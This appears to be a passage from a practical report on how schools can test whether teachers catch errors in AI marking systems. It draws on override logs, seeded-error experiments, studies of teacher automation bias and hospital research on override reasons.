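*LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even lower rate on Studitory, an Australian online study platform for pupils preparing for their final school exams. Between 31 January and 7 March 2026, the platform's live AI marker processed 3,166 answers, and users overrode the mark on 92 of them (2.91%). Nobody had recorded a reason for an override, and the fields for ratings and comments were empty. Xu and colleagues conclude that most marks stood without correction, but acknowledge that they cannot tell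 from the logs whether users agreed with the marks or just did not revise them.

The system can make serious mistakes. In an earlier test on a single tutor's work, it gave 1 mark out of 4 to an economics answer that the tutor had called a model response and given full marks. The question asked pupils to "discuss" a problem, and the system had a fixed rule that such answers must argue both sides. Xu and colleagues call the rule incorrect.

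Without reference marks, we can infer almost nothing from the 2.91% override rate about how well users were checking. If the AI was wrong on 1% of the answers, about 32 in all, at least 60 of the overrides replaced a correct mark. If it was wrong on 10%, or about 317 answers, users missed at least 225 errors.

Heavy use is also a poor sign of acceptance. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, studied 19 teachers in Washington State who tried the Colleague AI platform with their classes. In the median case, the AI graded 92.2% of pupils' submitted work. But teachers distrusted its scores, and 42% of survey respondents found its feedback not useful. One teacher found that the AI had marked some pupils out of 20 on a 10-point assessment. Pupils could also start the grading, so the 92.2% measures how often somebody ran the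 tool. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025), a fuller report on the same pilot, adds that teachers made the final decisions on grades.

A school with a product already in official use can log whether anyone opened each answer and for how long, since an unchanged mark is evidence of acceptance only if someone looked at it. The school can also have a teacher mark a random sample of the unchanged answers without seeing the system's marks, to estimate how many wrong marks were left unchanged.

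### The FeedbackWriter trial

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed data from a trial of FeedbackWriter at the University of Michigan. The tool, built on GPT-4o, checks an economics essay against about 35 rubric items, such as whether the student explained that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax. For each item, it highlights the relevant sentences, judges whether the essay meets the requirement, and suggests a comment. From January to April 2025, 11 teaching assistants on a course with 354 students used the tool for one assignment and a version without AI for another.

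The assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements and corrected 11.3%. These figures are approximate because the underlying counts add up to 583 fewer items than the paper's total. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* reports that the assistants "agreed with" 88% of the judgements, but the logs show only that they left them unchanged. The AI's judgement was already on the screen when they read the essay. In interviews, the assistants said they made up their own minds before checking it, but the tool did not record those initial judgements. The 88.7% is therefore an acceptance rate, and the share that reflects independent agreement is unknown.

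The assistants probably missed some of the AI's errors. The same AI procedure agreed with an expert on 84.6% of 2,100 rubric items across 60 essays. If the AI was wrong equally often on the essays the assistants reviewed, about 15% of its judgements needed correcting. The assistants corrected 11%, so they would have missed at least a quarter of the errors even if every correction was right. This estimate is rough because it relies on only one expert's judgements.

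The assistants changed about 4.7 judgements per first draft in one assignment but only 0.7 in the next. Lu and colleagues attribute the fall to clearer rubrics. Growing complacency among reviewers, which could also explain such a fall in many pilots, is less likely here because different assistants used the AI for each assignment. But each group had only five or six people, and one group may have checked more carefully than the other.

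Assistants using the AI also gave scores that were more consistent with one another. This could mean the AI helped them apply the rubric properly, or that they all relied on the same source.

Students who received the AI-assisted feedback wrote revisions that scored half a standard deviation higher. However, GPT-4o scored the revisions with the same procedure FeedbackWriter uses to judge essays, so the scores may favour what the tool had told students to fix. These students did no better than the others on a later test, and the assistants spent about as long grading as they did without the AI. No students received feedback from the AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the assistants' corrections improved the feedback.

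### Whether teacher and system beat the better of the two

To judge the value of human review, the team has to compare the accuracy of the teacher alone, the system alone and the teacher after seeing the recommendation. On pass-or-fail scripts, the teacher with the system beats the teacher alone if right switches outnumber wrong ones, and beats the system alone if right refusals outnumber wrong ones. In the 1,000-script example, 90 switches were right and 50 wrong, while 30 refusals were right and 30 wrong. Teachers who saw the recommendation therefore did better than teachers alone but only matched the system. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone, so these teachers just miss the standard.

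Most published combinations of people and AI also fail to outperform the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations on average. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

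The same researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the result in that earlier analysis depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. So if a system marks better than a department's teachers, having them review its marks will probably lose some of that advantage.

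These averages are a weak basis for predicting what will happen in any one school, because the experiments covered very different tasks and their results varied enormously. The 2026 analysis also relied on AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. A school can make the comparison with its own teachers by running a reveal phase with reference judgements.

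Ofqual's rules require human judgement in marking decisions in England, even if the system alone does best. But the school could not honestly present the teachers' review as protection against the system's errors, because in the example the review stopped only 30 of the system's 160 errors.

The school could also divide the work differently. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although their analysis cannot show that the division caused the improvement. In the 1,000-script example, the department could hide the system's recommendations from teachers and send the 200 disagreements to another teacher, who sees neither judgement. If that teacher is right on 70% of them, overall accuracy is (720 + 140) ÷ 1,000, or 86%, which is higher than that of either the first teacher or the system. The extra teacher has to be right on more than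 60% of the disagreements to improve on both, and these are likely to be the hardest scripts. The department would also have to find time for 200 more judgements, and the 80 errors shared by the first teacher and the system would still go unnoticed.

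## Testing whether teachers accept wrong recommendations

When a system is usually right, ordinary acceptance figures provide very little evidence about over-trust. Suppose the English department reveals pass-or-fail recommendations on 180 essays, and the system is wrong on nine. The teachers' first judgement was right on seven of those nine, and they switched to the wrong recommendation on four of the seven. The over-trust rate is 57%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 84%. A teacher who accepted every recommendation without reading the essays would get the right result on 171 of the 180, or 95%.

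The team can get more evidence by adding seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong recommendations. Errors that the teacher misses in a shadow pilot don't affect any pupil's result because the official mark is already locked, whereas in official use they could become a pupil's mark.

### Designing the errors

Seeded errors need to be tested on scripts with a reference mark that experts agreed on, since otherwise the "wrong" recommendation may be a reasonable opinion. Old scripts from pupils the teacher has never taught are safest, because a false low mark on a current pupil's essay could affect how the teacher sees that pupil, even if the official mark stays the same.

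The best models for seeded errors are the system's own mistakes in the silent phase, which might include overlooking pages, marking essays down for weak spelling or giving brilliant essays middling marks. The reasons on the screen also have to fit the wrong mark. If a 12 appears beside a paragraph praising a superb essay, the test only measures whether teachers notice contradictions. The team can ask the system to justify a 12 for an essay worth 20, then have a teacher check that the justification is believable.

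The errors should vary in size and direction. On essays marked out of 30, the team might use errors of four, six and nine marks, half too harsh and half too lenient, with some moving an essay across a cut score. An error of one or two marks is too small if the experts often differ by that much. The team also has to write down what counts as accepting an error, for example a final mark closer to the seeded mark than to the reference mark.

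For some judgements, such as referrals for support, real cases may be too sensitive or too rare to use. The team can instead write fictional pupil files and ask specialists to check them. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small breast-imaging study, used synthetic cases that experts had reviewed.

### What 60 seeded errors can show

Suppose the department's six teachers see 60 seeded errors on essays they had first judged correctly, and they accept 45. The over-trust rate is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 63% to 84%. (The Wilson interval works better than the usual formula in small samples.) The department can't tell whether the true rate is 65% or 80%, but it can be fairly sure that its teachers accept more than half of such errors.

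The 60 responses are not independent because each teacher responded to ten errors. If the intraclass correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the interval widens to about 58% to 87%.

Even if the teachers accept none of the 60 wrong recommendations, their true acceptance rate could still be near 5%, just as the misconduct detector's true rate of false accusations could be after it made none in 60 cases. If an exam board's system made 2,000 errors a year, teachers who accepted 5% of them would approve 100 wrong marks.

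### Mixing them with correct recommendations

If half the recommendations are wrong, teachers will soon stop trusting any of them, and the test will show how they treat a bad system. The share of wrong recommendations should therefore be close to the error rate from the silent phase. The team can control this share by using only old scripts for which it already knows whether the system was right.

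This means the test requires a lot of marking. If teachers' first judgement is right on 80% of scripts, the team needs about 75 seeded errors to get 60 it can use. At an error rate of 10%, that means 750 scripts, or 125 hours of marking at ten minutes each. Raising the rate to 20% halves the work, but probably makes teachers more suspicious than they would be in official use. Departments that mark short answers can use a realistic rate much more easily.

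An experiment with radiologists suggests that a test could also underestimate teachers' over-trust if one of the first few recommendations is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated, so these figures do not describe any real product.

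Seeded errors on randomly chosen scripts may also be easier to catch than the system's own errors. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a tutoring experiment in which tutors working without AI were wrong on 52% of the items that the AI got wrong, but on only 25% of those it got right. The AI's errors fell mostly on items that people also found hard. A team that seeds errors only on straightforward essays will therefore overestimate how often teachers catch the system's own errors, so it should also seed errors on essays that experienced markers needed time to agree on.

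### Comparing with cases shown without advice

Chen and colleagues asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Each person judged 20 responses without AI advice, as a comparison, and 20 in each of several conditions with AI advice that was right 80% of the time.

On the items that the AI got wrong, tutors were wrong 52% of the time without its advice and 65% to 75% of the time with it, depending on how the screen presented the advice. The advice raised their error rate by 14 to 23 percentage points. For members of the public, the rate rose from 54% to between 76% and 84%.

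In a reveal phase, the teacher's locked first mark provides most of this comparison. But teachers sometimes change their minds when they reread an essay, even without seeing a recommendation. The team can measure how often this happens by returning some scripts with no recommendation and asking for a second mark. If teachers abandon a correct judgement on 5% of those scripts and on 75% of the scripts with seeded errors, the recommendation accounts for about 70 of those 75 percentage points.

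If six teachers mark the same script, two can see it with a correct recommendation, two with a seeded error and two with no recommendation. The team rotates the teachers through these conditions from script to script, so differences between the conditions can't come from one teacher being careless or one set of essays being hard.

### Telling the staff

Teachers should know before they start that some recommendations will be wrong on purpose, but not how many or which ones. The warning will probably make them more careful, so the test is more likely to understate over-trust than overstate it. Keeping the test secret would give a more natural result, but teachers who discovered it later would have good reason to distrust the rest of the pilot.

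Soon after the last script, each teacher should privately see which recommendations were seeded, what the reference marks were, and how they responded. The school should see only the group's results. Without this debriefing, a teacher might keep believing that the system gives too much weight to spelling because of three errors the team invented, or adopt one of the false marks as a standard.

The analyst also has to label seeded recommendations in the log so nobody counts them as the system's mistakes. If a seeded recommendation leads a teacher to question a locked mark on a live script, the blind recheck should still go ahead, because the teacher may have noticed a real fault.

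### The Greek experiment

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise in the teacher's own subject. Each teacher also saw a list stating which of the answer's five parts were correct, next to a deliberately wrong score of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed this score to either a colleague or an AI system. The teacher then entered their own score.

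For about half the teachers, four of the five parts were correct, so the work deserved 8 and the score of 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one part was correct, so the work deserved 2 and the same score was too lenient. The main measure, which the paper calls the grading fairness gap, was the distance between the teacher's score and the deserved one.

| Score shown | Deserved score | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" |
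|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Press coverage reported that the gap was 22% larger when the harsh score was labelled as coming from the AI. After adjusting for subject, county and teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.302 points on the ten-point scale (95% interval 0.1 to 0.5), which is 22% of the average gap of 1.386 points under the colleague label. The figure does not mean that 22% more teachers accepted the harsh score, or that pupils got 22% fewer marks.

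The averages in the table differ by only 0.20 points, which is 14% of the colleague gap. About a third of the published effect therefore comes from the statistical adjustments. Adjustment is legitimate in a randomised experiment, but it is a little uncomfortable when it changes the estimate this much.

The label made no statistically significant difference for lenient scores. The interval for its effect runs from −0.63 to 0.41 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. However, the label's effect did differ between the two cases in a model that combined them.

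The table also shows that teachers corrected overly lenient scores less fully than overly harsh ones, whether the score was labelled as coming from the AI or a colleague. Dolan (2026) writes in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that teachers corrected overly generous grades "equally well", but this is true only of the comparison between the AI and the colleague. A school that planted only harsh errors would miss the difference between lenient and harsh errors.

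#### How far the result goes

The experiment compares the effects of two labels. The gaps do not measure over-trust, because no group of teachers marked without seeing a score, so nobody knows how close to 8 or 2 they would have come alone. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the 5, they were on average more than a point away from the deserved score, which suggests that any earlier mark on the page can be a problem. A school can check this by attributing some of its seeded errors to a second marker, as long as it reveals this in the debriefing.

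Each teacher also marked only one exercise, in a survey that typically took seven minutes. The list of correct parts made the answer almost obvious, and real essays have no such list. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity and tiredness could make teachers rely more on the AI or exercise more independent judgement.

The researchers registered the study in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. But the public entry, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), lists only two groups, human and AI, and 600 planned participants. It doesn't mention a split between harsh and lenient scores, though this may appear in a part of the registration that isn't public. Until the split is shown to have been registered, or someone repeats the result, the contrast between harsh and lenient errors deserves less confidence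 than a fully registered finding.

Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* says that younger, more highly educated and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The paper supports a narrower claim, that the gap was significantly larger with the AI label than with the colleague label in those groups, while the difference between labels was small in the others. This finding does not compare how many AI errors each group missed, and the paper advises caution because the ranges of uncertainty for some groups overlap.

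Teachers' stated opinions were a poor guide to their behaviour. They rated the supposed AI as less able than the supposed colleague, yet left more of its harsh error uncorrected. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability, which is hard to reconcile with those lower ratings. The teachers also gave the ratings after they had marked, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. In a pilot, a survey on whether staff trust the system can't replace a test of whether they catch its errors.

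The same researchers have registered experiments that fill some of the gaps, although the registry entries give no results. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) includes one group with no AI suggestion, one with an AI grade and one with an AI grade and a short rationale. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) plan to use real handwritten scripts and an AI assistant set to be either fair or harsh.

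### Weaker signs of over-trust

A school without seeded errors still has its logs. Some patterns in them are worth a closer look, but each has an innocent explanation.

| Pattern in the log | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very short review times | Teachers accept without rereading | They remember the essay, or the answer is short and plainly right |
| Acceptance rises over the weeks | Checking has become careless | Later essays are easier, or teachers have learnt where the system is reliable |
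| Acceptance is the same at high and low confidence | Nobody reads the confidence label | The label doesn't track accuracy, so ignoring it is sensible |

Long review times do not necessarily mean accurate reviews. In the tutoring experiment, tutors spent about 6 seconds on an item when they saw only the AI's verdict and 10 to 12 seconds when they also saw an explanation, but the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. They may have spent the extra time reading the explanation instead of what the tutor had said to the student.

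A few seeded errors can often show why teachers have started accepting more recommendations. Suppose teachers accept 80% of all recommendations in the first month and 90% in the third. If they accept the same share of seeded errors in both months, they have probably learnt when to trust the system, or the essays have changed. If that share rises from 40% to 65%, they have probably become careless. To make this comparison, the team has to spread the errors over the whole run and keep them equally hard to spot.

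The analyst can use results from the silent phase to check whether the confidence label is informative. If the system was right on 95% of the essays it labelled high confidence and 70% of those it labelled low confidence, teachers who treat both alike are ignoring useful information. If it was right on 85% of each, the school should remove the label.

### Judging first and reading explanations

Having teachers judge first should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number a person sees, but there is little evidence for this among teachers. The Greek teachers all saw the score before entering their own, and Chen and colleagues did not compare different orders.

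A department can make the comparison itself by planting the same kinds of error in the recommendations for two random sets of scripts. Suppose teachers end with the wrong result on 12 of 30 scripts when they judge first, and on 21 of 30 when they see the recommendation first. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 24 points. Judging first would almost certainly reduce wrong results, but the department could not tell by how much.

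Explanations are less certain to help. Chen and colleagues found that written reasons made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On items that the AI got wrong, tutors made errors 66% of the time when they saw only its verdict and 75% of the time when they saw written reasons. Highlighting the relevant words in the tutor's response had no significant effect.

Research on doctors suggests the same. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. For essays, showing teachers the paragraph that lost the marks may therefore be more useful than giving them a fluent argument for the mark, since they can read the paragraph and decide for themselves. This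 is a guess based on other fields, but a school can test it by showing teachers both versions with the same seeded errors.

### Displayed confidence

Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026), in *Smarter Together*, tested explanations and confidence labels with 14 primary maths teachers in Singapore. Each teacher marked 32 short answers under time pressure. They could mark each answer unaided or open the AI's mark, which was labelled high or low confidence, and then keep or change it. Half the answers had a step-by-step explanation and half had a summary.

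The label strongly affected how often teachers kept the AI's mark. With step-by-step explanations, they kept it on 84% of answers labelled high-confidence and 48% of those labelled low-confidence. With summaries, the figures were 73% and 38%. These rates don't measure whether the label helped teachers find errors, which is clearer from the results for the AI marks they opened.

| Explanation | Confidence | Wrong AI marks that teachers changed | Right AI marks that teachers kept |
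|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | High | 57% | 95% |
| Step by step | Low | 62% | 86% |
| Summary | High | 64% | 87% |
| Summary | Low | 69% | 64% |

With either kind of explanation, the share of errors teachers caught was only 5 percentage points higher when the AI's confidence was low. They also overturned far more correct marks, especially with summaries. The low-confidence label seems to have made them more suspicious in general, but not much better at telling right marks from wrong ones. High-confidence errors are the most worrying, because teachers who opened those marks and saw step-by-step explanations left 43% of the errors in place. In interviews, some teachers said a mark seemed likely to be correct if the AI was using the right rubric.

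These percentages come from at most 448 decisions by 14 teachers, and differences of 5 points could easily be due to chance. Geniebook funded the research and employed the teachers and two of the three researchers. The study gives schools good reason to test their own confidence labels, but it is weak evidence for choosing a particular design.

### Training

Telling teachers that AI makes mistakes is easy, but probably not enough. Rigissa Megalokonomou, a researcher on the Greek experiment, told Monash University that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test any training.

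A trial by the same team was designed to do so. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?*, planned to recruit 1,200 Greek teachers, half of whom would start an eight-week course later than the others. In the last three weeks, 300 of the first group would learn to oversee AI, while the other 300 learnt about digital tools without AI. All would then mark exercises with AI recommendations of varying strictness. Comparing the two groups of 300 is valuable because it separates the effect of oversight training from that of a general AI course. The trial was due to end in June 2026, but the registry entry contains no results.

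Completing a course is no evidence that it worked. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, used a better test. It compared trained doctors who received wrong AI advice with others, also trained, who received error-free advice.

Uma and colleagues recommend regular sessions in which teachers assess a mixture of right and wrong AI marks. The wrong marks can come from seeded errors. After the first set of scripts, half the teachers could go through the errors they missed, and then all the teachers could mark a second set with new errors. The second set needs some kinds of error that the training did not cover, because if both sets contain scripts with missing pages, an improvement may only mean that teachers have learnt to count pages.

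### Teachers who refuse good advice

A teacher who rejects every recommendation will catch every seeded error. The team therefore also has to count how often teachers change a wrong judgement after seeing a correct recommendation, or it may reward teachers for rejecting correct ones.

Suppose a warning about AI errors makes the teachers in the earlier 1,000-script example a third less likely to switch, whether the system is right or wrong. Correct switches fall from 90 to 60, and wrong ones from 50 to about 33. The warning reduces over-trust considerably, but it also cuts the net gain from using the system from 40 correct results to about 27, which lowers the teachers' accuracy from 84% to just under 83%.

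The tutors in the experiment by Chen and colleagues had a similar problem. When they saw only the AI's verdict, they were wrong on 21% of the items it got right, compared with 13% for members of the public. The tutors were better at rejecting its wrong verdicts, but the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, so their resistance lost them more correct answers than it gained. Across all conditions, the tutors were right on 71% of items and the public on 75%, while the AI alone was right on 80%. These "experienced" tutors had an average age of 22, so the result may not apply to teachers with 20 years in the classroom.

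Specialists can underuse AI too. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Teachers could easily make the second mistake in marking, because when a teacher and an AI both overrate fluent prose, their agreement is weaker evidence for a mark than it seems.

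A team can find out whether teachers distrust AI in particular or advice in general by changing only the stated source of the advice. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, did this with 372 Danish family doctors, who judged cases before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. The signal was equally accurate for everyone, but it was labelled as an AI prediction for some doctors and as the result of a familiar test for others. A school could present correct recommendations as coming from either the AI or a second marker, and explain this in the debriefing.

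Some teachers refuse to use AI for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Several teachers interviewed for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) refused to let AI mark quizzes, even though they could easily have checked its marks against an answer key. One regarded checking students' work as the teacher's job and expected students to see AI marking as a shortcut. Another thought students would conclude that a teacher who admitted using AI did not work hard. Evidence of greater accuracy is unlikely to change these teachers' minds, and the acceptance rate alone would not distinguish them from colleagues who had found a real fault in the system.

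## Recording reasons for rejection and missing evidence

If a teacher rejects a recommended mark of 21 because the system never received the last page of the essay, the school has a fault to repair. To find such faults, the team needs a reason for each rejection, recorded in a form it can count.

### Seven rejection codes

The reason fields on the study platform Studitory went unused, so an empty comment box is not enough. A teacher can choose a code from a short list in a few seconds, and these seven cover most refusals in marking.

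| Code | School example | Where the team looks next |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The system credits Banquo with a speech by Lady Macbeth | The same claim in other outputs |
| Criteria misapplied | It takes marks off for missing historical context, which the mark scheme does not ask for | The prompt and the mark scheme |
| Evidence missing | It never received page four | The log's record of inputs |
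| Evidence misread | The pupil quotes a critic in order to disagree, and the system treats the critic's view as the pupil's | Other essays that quote critics |
| Unfair or impermissible ground | It lowers a mark because of the pupil's dialect, which the mark scheme does not penalise | The named official, on the same day |
| Right judgement, unusable explanation | A mark of 12 is right, but the comments describe a superb essay | The comments, separately from the mark |
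| Professional disagreement | The teacher finds an unusual reading of the play well supported, and the system does not | The reference panel |

With small changes, the codes also work for predictions and referrals. For example, a dropout score that is based on a pupil's race belongs under "unfair or impermissible ground".

Teachers in the Colleague AI pilot in Washington State complained about several of these faults. Tian and colleagues quote an engineering teacher who said that the AI "took points off for things not in the rubric", and an English teacher whose students could not understand why very positive feedback came with a low score. These complaints came from surveys, discussions and interviews, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. The study's codebook lists 29 mentions of trouble setting up assessments and only two of inconsistent grading, but teachers may just have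 talked most about whatever held them up first.

The code for unusable explanations needs its own question on the form, because a teacher who agrees with the mark won't record a reason for rejection. The question "Could you give these comments to the pupil?" is enough.

A code records what the teacher thought, and the teacher may be wrong. In the earlier example with 1,000 scripts, teachers refused 60 recommendations and were right in 30 of those cases. Suppose they gave "evidence missing" as the reason for 18 refusals and were right in 15, but gave "professional disagreement" for 24 and were right in only 7. The numbers are small, but the school should probably take objections about missing evidence seriously and ask the department to discuss the professional disagreements.

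### What happened to override reasons in hospitals

Hospitals have collected reasons like these for years, but many of the records are nearly useless. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the software shows a warning, and a doctor who overrides it can usually pick a reason from a list.

Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) collected a year of drug interaction warnings from ten American sites for *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*. Users overrode 91% of about 3.1 million warnings. The sites offered between 3 and 100 reasons each, and 89 of the 177 reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions. Some sites used one list for every type of warning, so a doctor could override an interaction warning on the ground that the patient was not pregnant. Users chose irrelevant reasons almost 85,000 times, about 4% of all the reasons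 they gave. Wright and colleagues suspect that many people pick the top reason or a random one to get past the screen, but they did not test this.

Short lists of reasons do not guarantee good records either. Two of the sites offered only three reasons and made giving one optional. Users gave a reason for 8% of overrides at one site and 82% at the other.

Doctors in two Saudi hospitals had to choose an entry from a menu each time they overrode a medication warning. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, found 4.2 million overrides in two and a half years. The most common entry, at 43%, was "physician approved override", which only restates that a doctor overrode the warning. Another 38% were "no overridden reason selected". Doctors could also type a reason, but 68% of the 13,461 typed entries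 were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". The software produced more than three warnings for every drug ordered for inpatients. Alsaidan and colleagues think the many warnings about duplicate drugs could have caused fatigue, though they did not measure it.

A sensible reason for an override may not accurately record what the doctor does. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied overrides in primary care practices and found that the most common reason doctors gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. The researchers checked the records for 121 of these overrides that they considered appropriate, and found the monitoring in only 43. They sampled the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the figure may be better for doctors in general.

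Some menus of rejection reasons let people postpone the decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a warning about high blood pressure in kidney patients, recorded 742 overrides. In 650 of them, doctors said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These may be good ideas, but they don't explain what was wrong with the recommendation. A school should therefore leave "will look again later" off its list, or record those cases as unfinished.

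Reasons composed after the fact are harder to detect. The form asks for a reason once the person has decided, and someone who refused out of habit can easily find a respectable one. None of these studies tested how often this happens. In a reveal phase, the teacher can type a few words with the locked mark, such as "ignores second half of the question". If the same point later appears as the reason for refusing a recommended mark of 21, the teacher had it in mind before seeing the recommendation. A new reason isn't necessarily false, because the teacher may have reread the essay after seeing the recommendation, but the analyst should check more of these against the scripts.

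Override reasons can still be very useful to anyone who reads them. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) reviewed typed comments on 120 warning rules at an American hospital group and found that 62 were broken and 13 more could be improved. One rule kept recommending a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients already taking one called carvedilol. Doctors responded with comments such as "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". The rule made this mistake because its list of beta blockers left out carvedilol.

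Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by the share of warnings that drew a comment, and this ranking was slightly worse than a random order at identifying faulty rules. When they ranked the rules by words and punctuation in the comments that suggested annoyance, 16 of the top 20 had a fault, compared with about 12 in a random order. The comments averaged 25 characters, so the hospital group decided that its staff could read every one. A school with 60 refusals can do the same.

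### Building the codes from teachers' own words

The seven codes are a starting point. Teachers may have objections that nobody foresaw, so the team should begin with free text.

1. In the first week of the reveal phase, ask teachers to explain each refusal in one sentence, without showing them any codes.
2. Write each sentence on a card and have two people sort the cards into groups by what went wrong. Wright and colleagues sorted their 177 reasons in a similar way, in several rounds, and ended with 12 categories.
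3. Compare the groups with the seven codes. Add a code only if several refusals need it and the school would respond to them differently.
4. Give each code a one-line rule and an example of a case that just misses it.
5. Have two people separately code the same fresh sample of about 100 reasons, or all of them if there are fewer.

Suppose the two coders agree on 80 of the 100 reasons, and would have agreed on 25 by chance. Cohen's kappa is then (0.80 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 0.73. The 20 disagreements are more useful than the kappa. If 14 of them are between "criteria misapplied" and "professional disagreement", the team needs a clearer rule for those two. It could count a rejection as "criteria misapplied" only if the teacher can point to a line in the mark scheme that the system did not follow. After changing a rule, the coders should test it on new reasons, because they have already discussed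 the old ones.

The hospital studies give only a rough idea of what kappa to expect. In the study by Slight and colleagues, two reviewers reached 0.84 when judging whether doctors had done what they said they would. In the Saudi study, two assessors reached 0.62 on whether the software should have shown a warning and 0.71 on whether the doctor was right to override it. Neither study reports a kappa for sorting the reasons.

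The use of "other" needs a limit, or teachers will choose it whenever a reason takes effort to classify. Prescribers in the study by Slight and colleagues chose it for 98 of 496 overrides and explained themselves in only 18, although they were supposed to type the details. Making the text box compulsory might only produce more meaningless entries like "Gjgfh". It is better to have the analyst read every "other" once a week, ask the teacher about it while they still remember the script, and move it to an existing code where one fits. If more than about 10% are still "other" after that, the list probably lacks a code.

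The form should open with no code selected. The team can show half the teachers the list of codes in one order and half in the reverse order. If "factual error" accounts for 30% of rejections when listed first and 12% when listed last, with similar scripts, teachers are partly choosing by position. To look for fatigue, the analyst can compare the reasons given for the first ten scripts in a sitting with those for the last ten. A rise in "other" or in one-word explanations suggests the sittings are too long.

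### Five kinds of missing evidence

"Evidence missing" is the code that most needs a second question, because the right response depends on why the evidence is missing.

| Kind | School example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | A pupil explained in class why he had stopped handing in homework | Decide whether anyone should record it, or leave it to the teacher |
| Recorded but not supplied | The attendance office has the reasons for a pupil's absences, but the system gets only the total | Supply it and test whether it helps |
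| Supplied but unreadable | Page four is a grey smear | Rescan it, and make the system report pages it cannot read |
| Deliberately excluded | The team removed names and medical details | Leave it out, and write down why |
| Not yet in existence | A pupil joined last week and has no marks | Wait, assess the pupil, or decide without the system |

Unrecorded evidence is the easiest to overlook because it leaves no gap in any file. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of patients who arrive at hospital with internal bleeding. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but a common risk score does not include them, and the record of a patient who has rarely seen a doctor may not mention them. An emergency doctor can ask the patient. Similarly, a form tutor may know that a pupil looks after a sick parent when the school's records do not show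 it. The school could add a field for caring duties, but then it would hold a sensitive fact about the family, and pupils might stop telling their tutors such things. It is often better not to record the conversation and to let the tutor decide.

When the missing evidence is already recorded elsewhere, the fix is usually technical. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes warnings about pairs of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Prescribers overrode these warnings when a heart tracing showed that the patient's rhythm was normal, and the researchers concluded that the software should use a recent tracing. Similarly, a system that flags dropout risk and counts 20 days in hospital as 20 days of truancy needs data on the reasons for absence.

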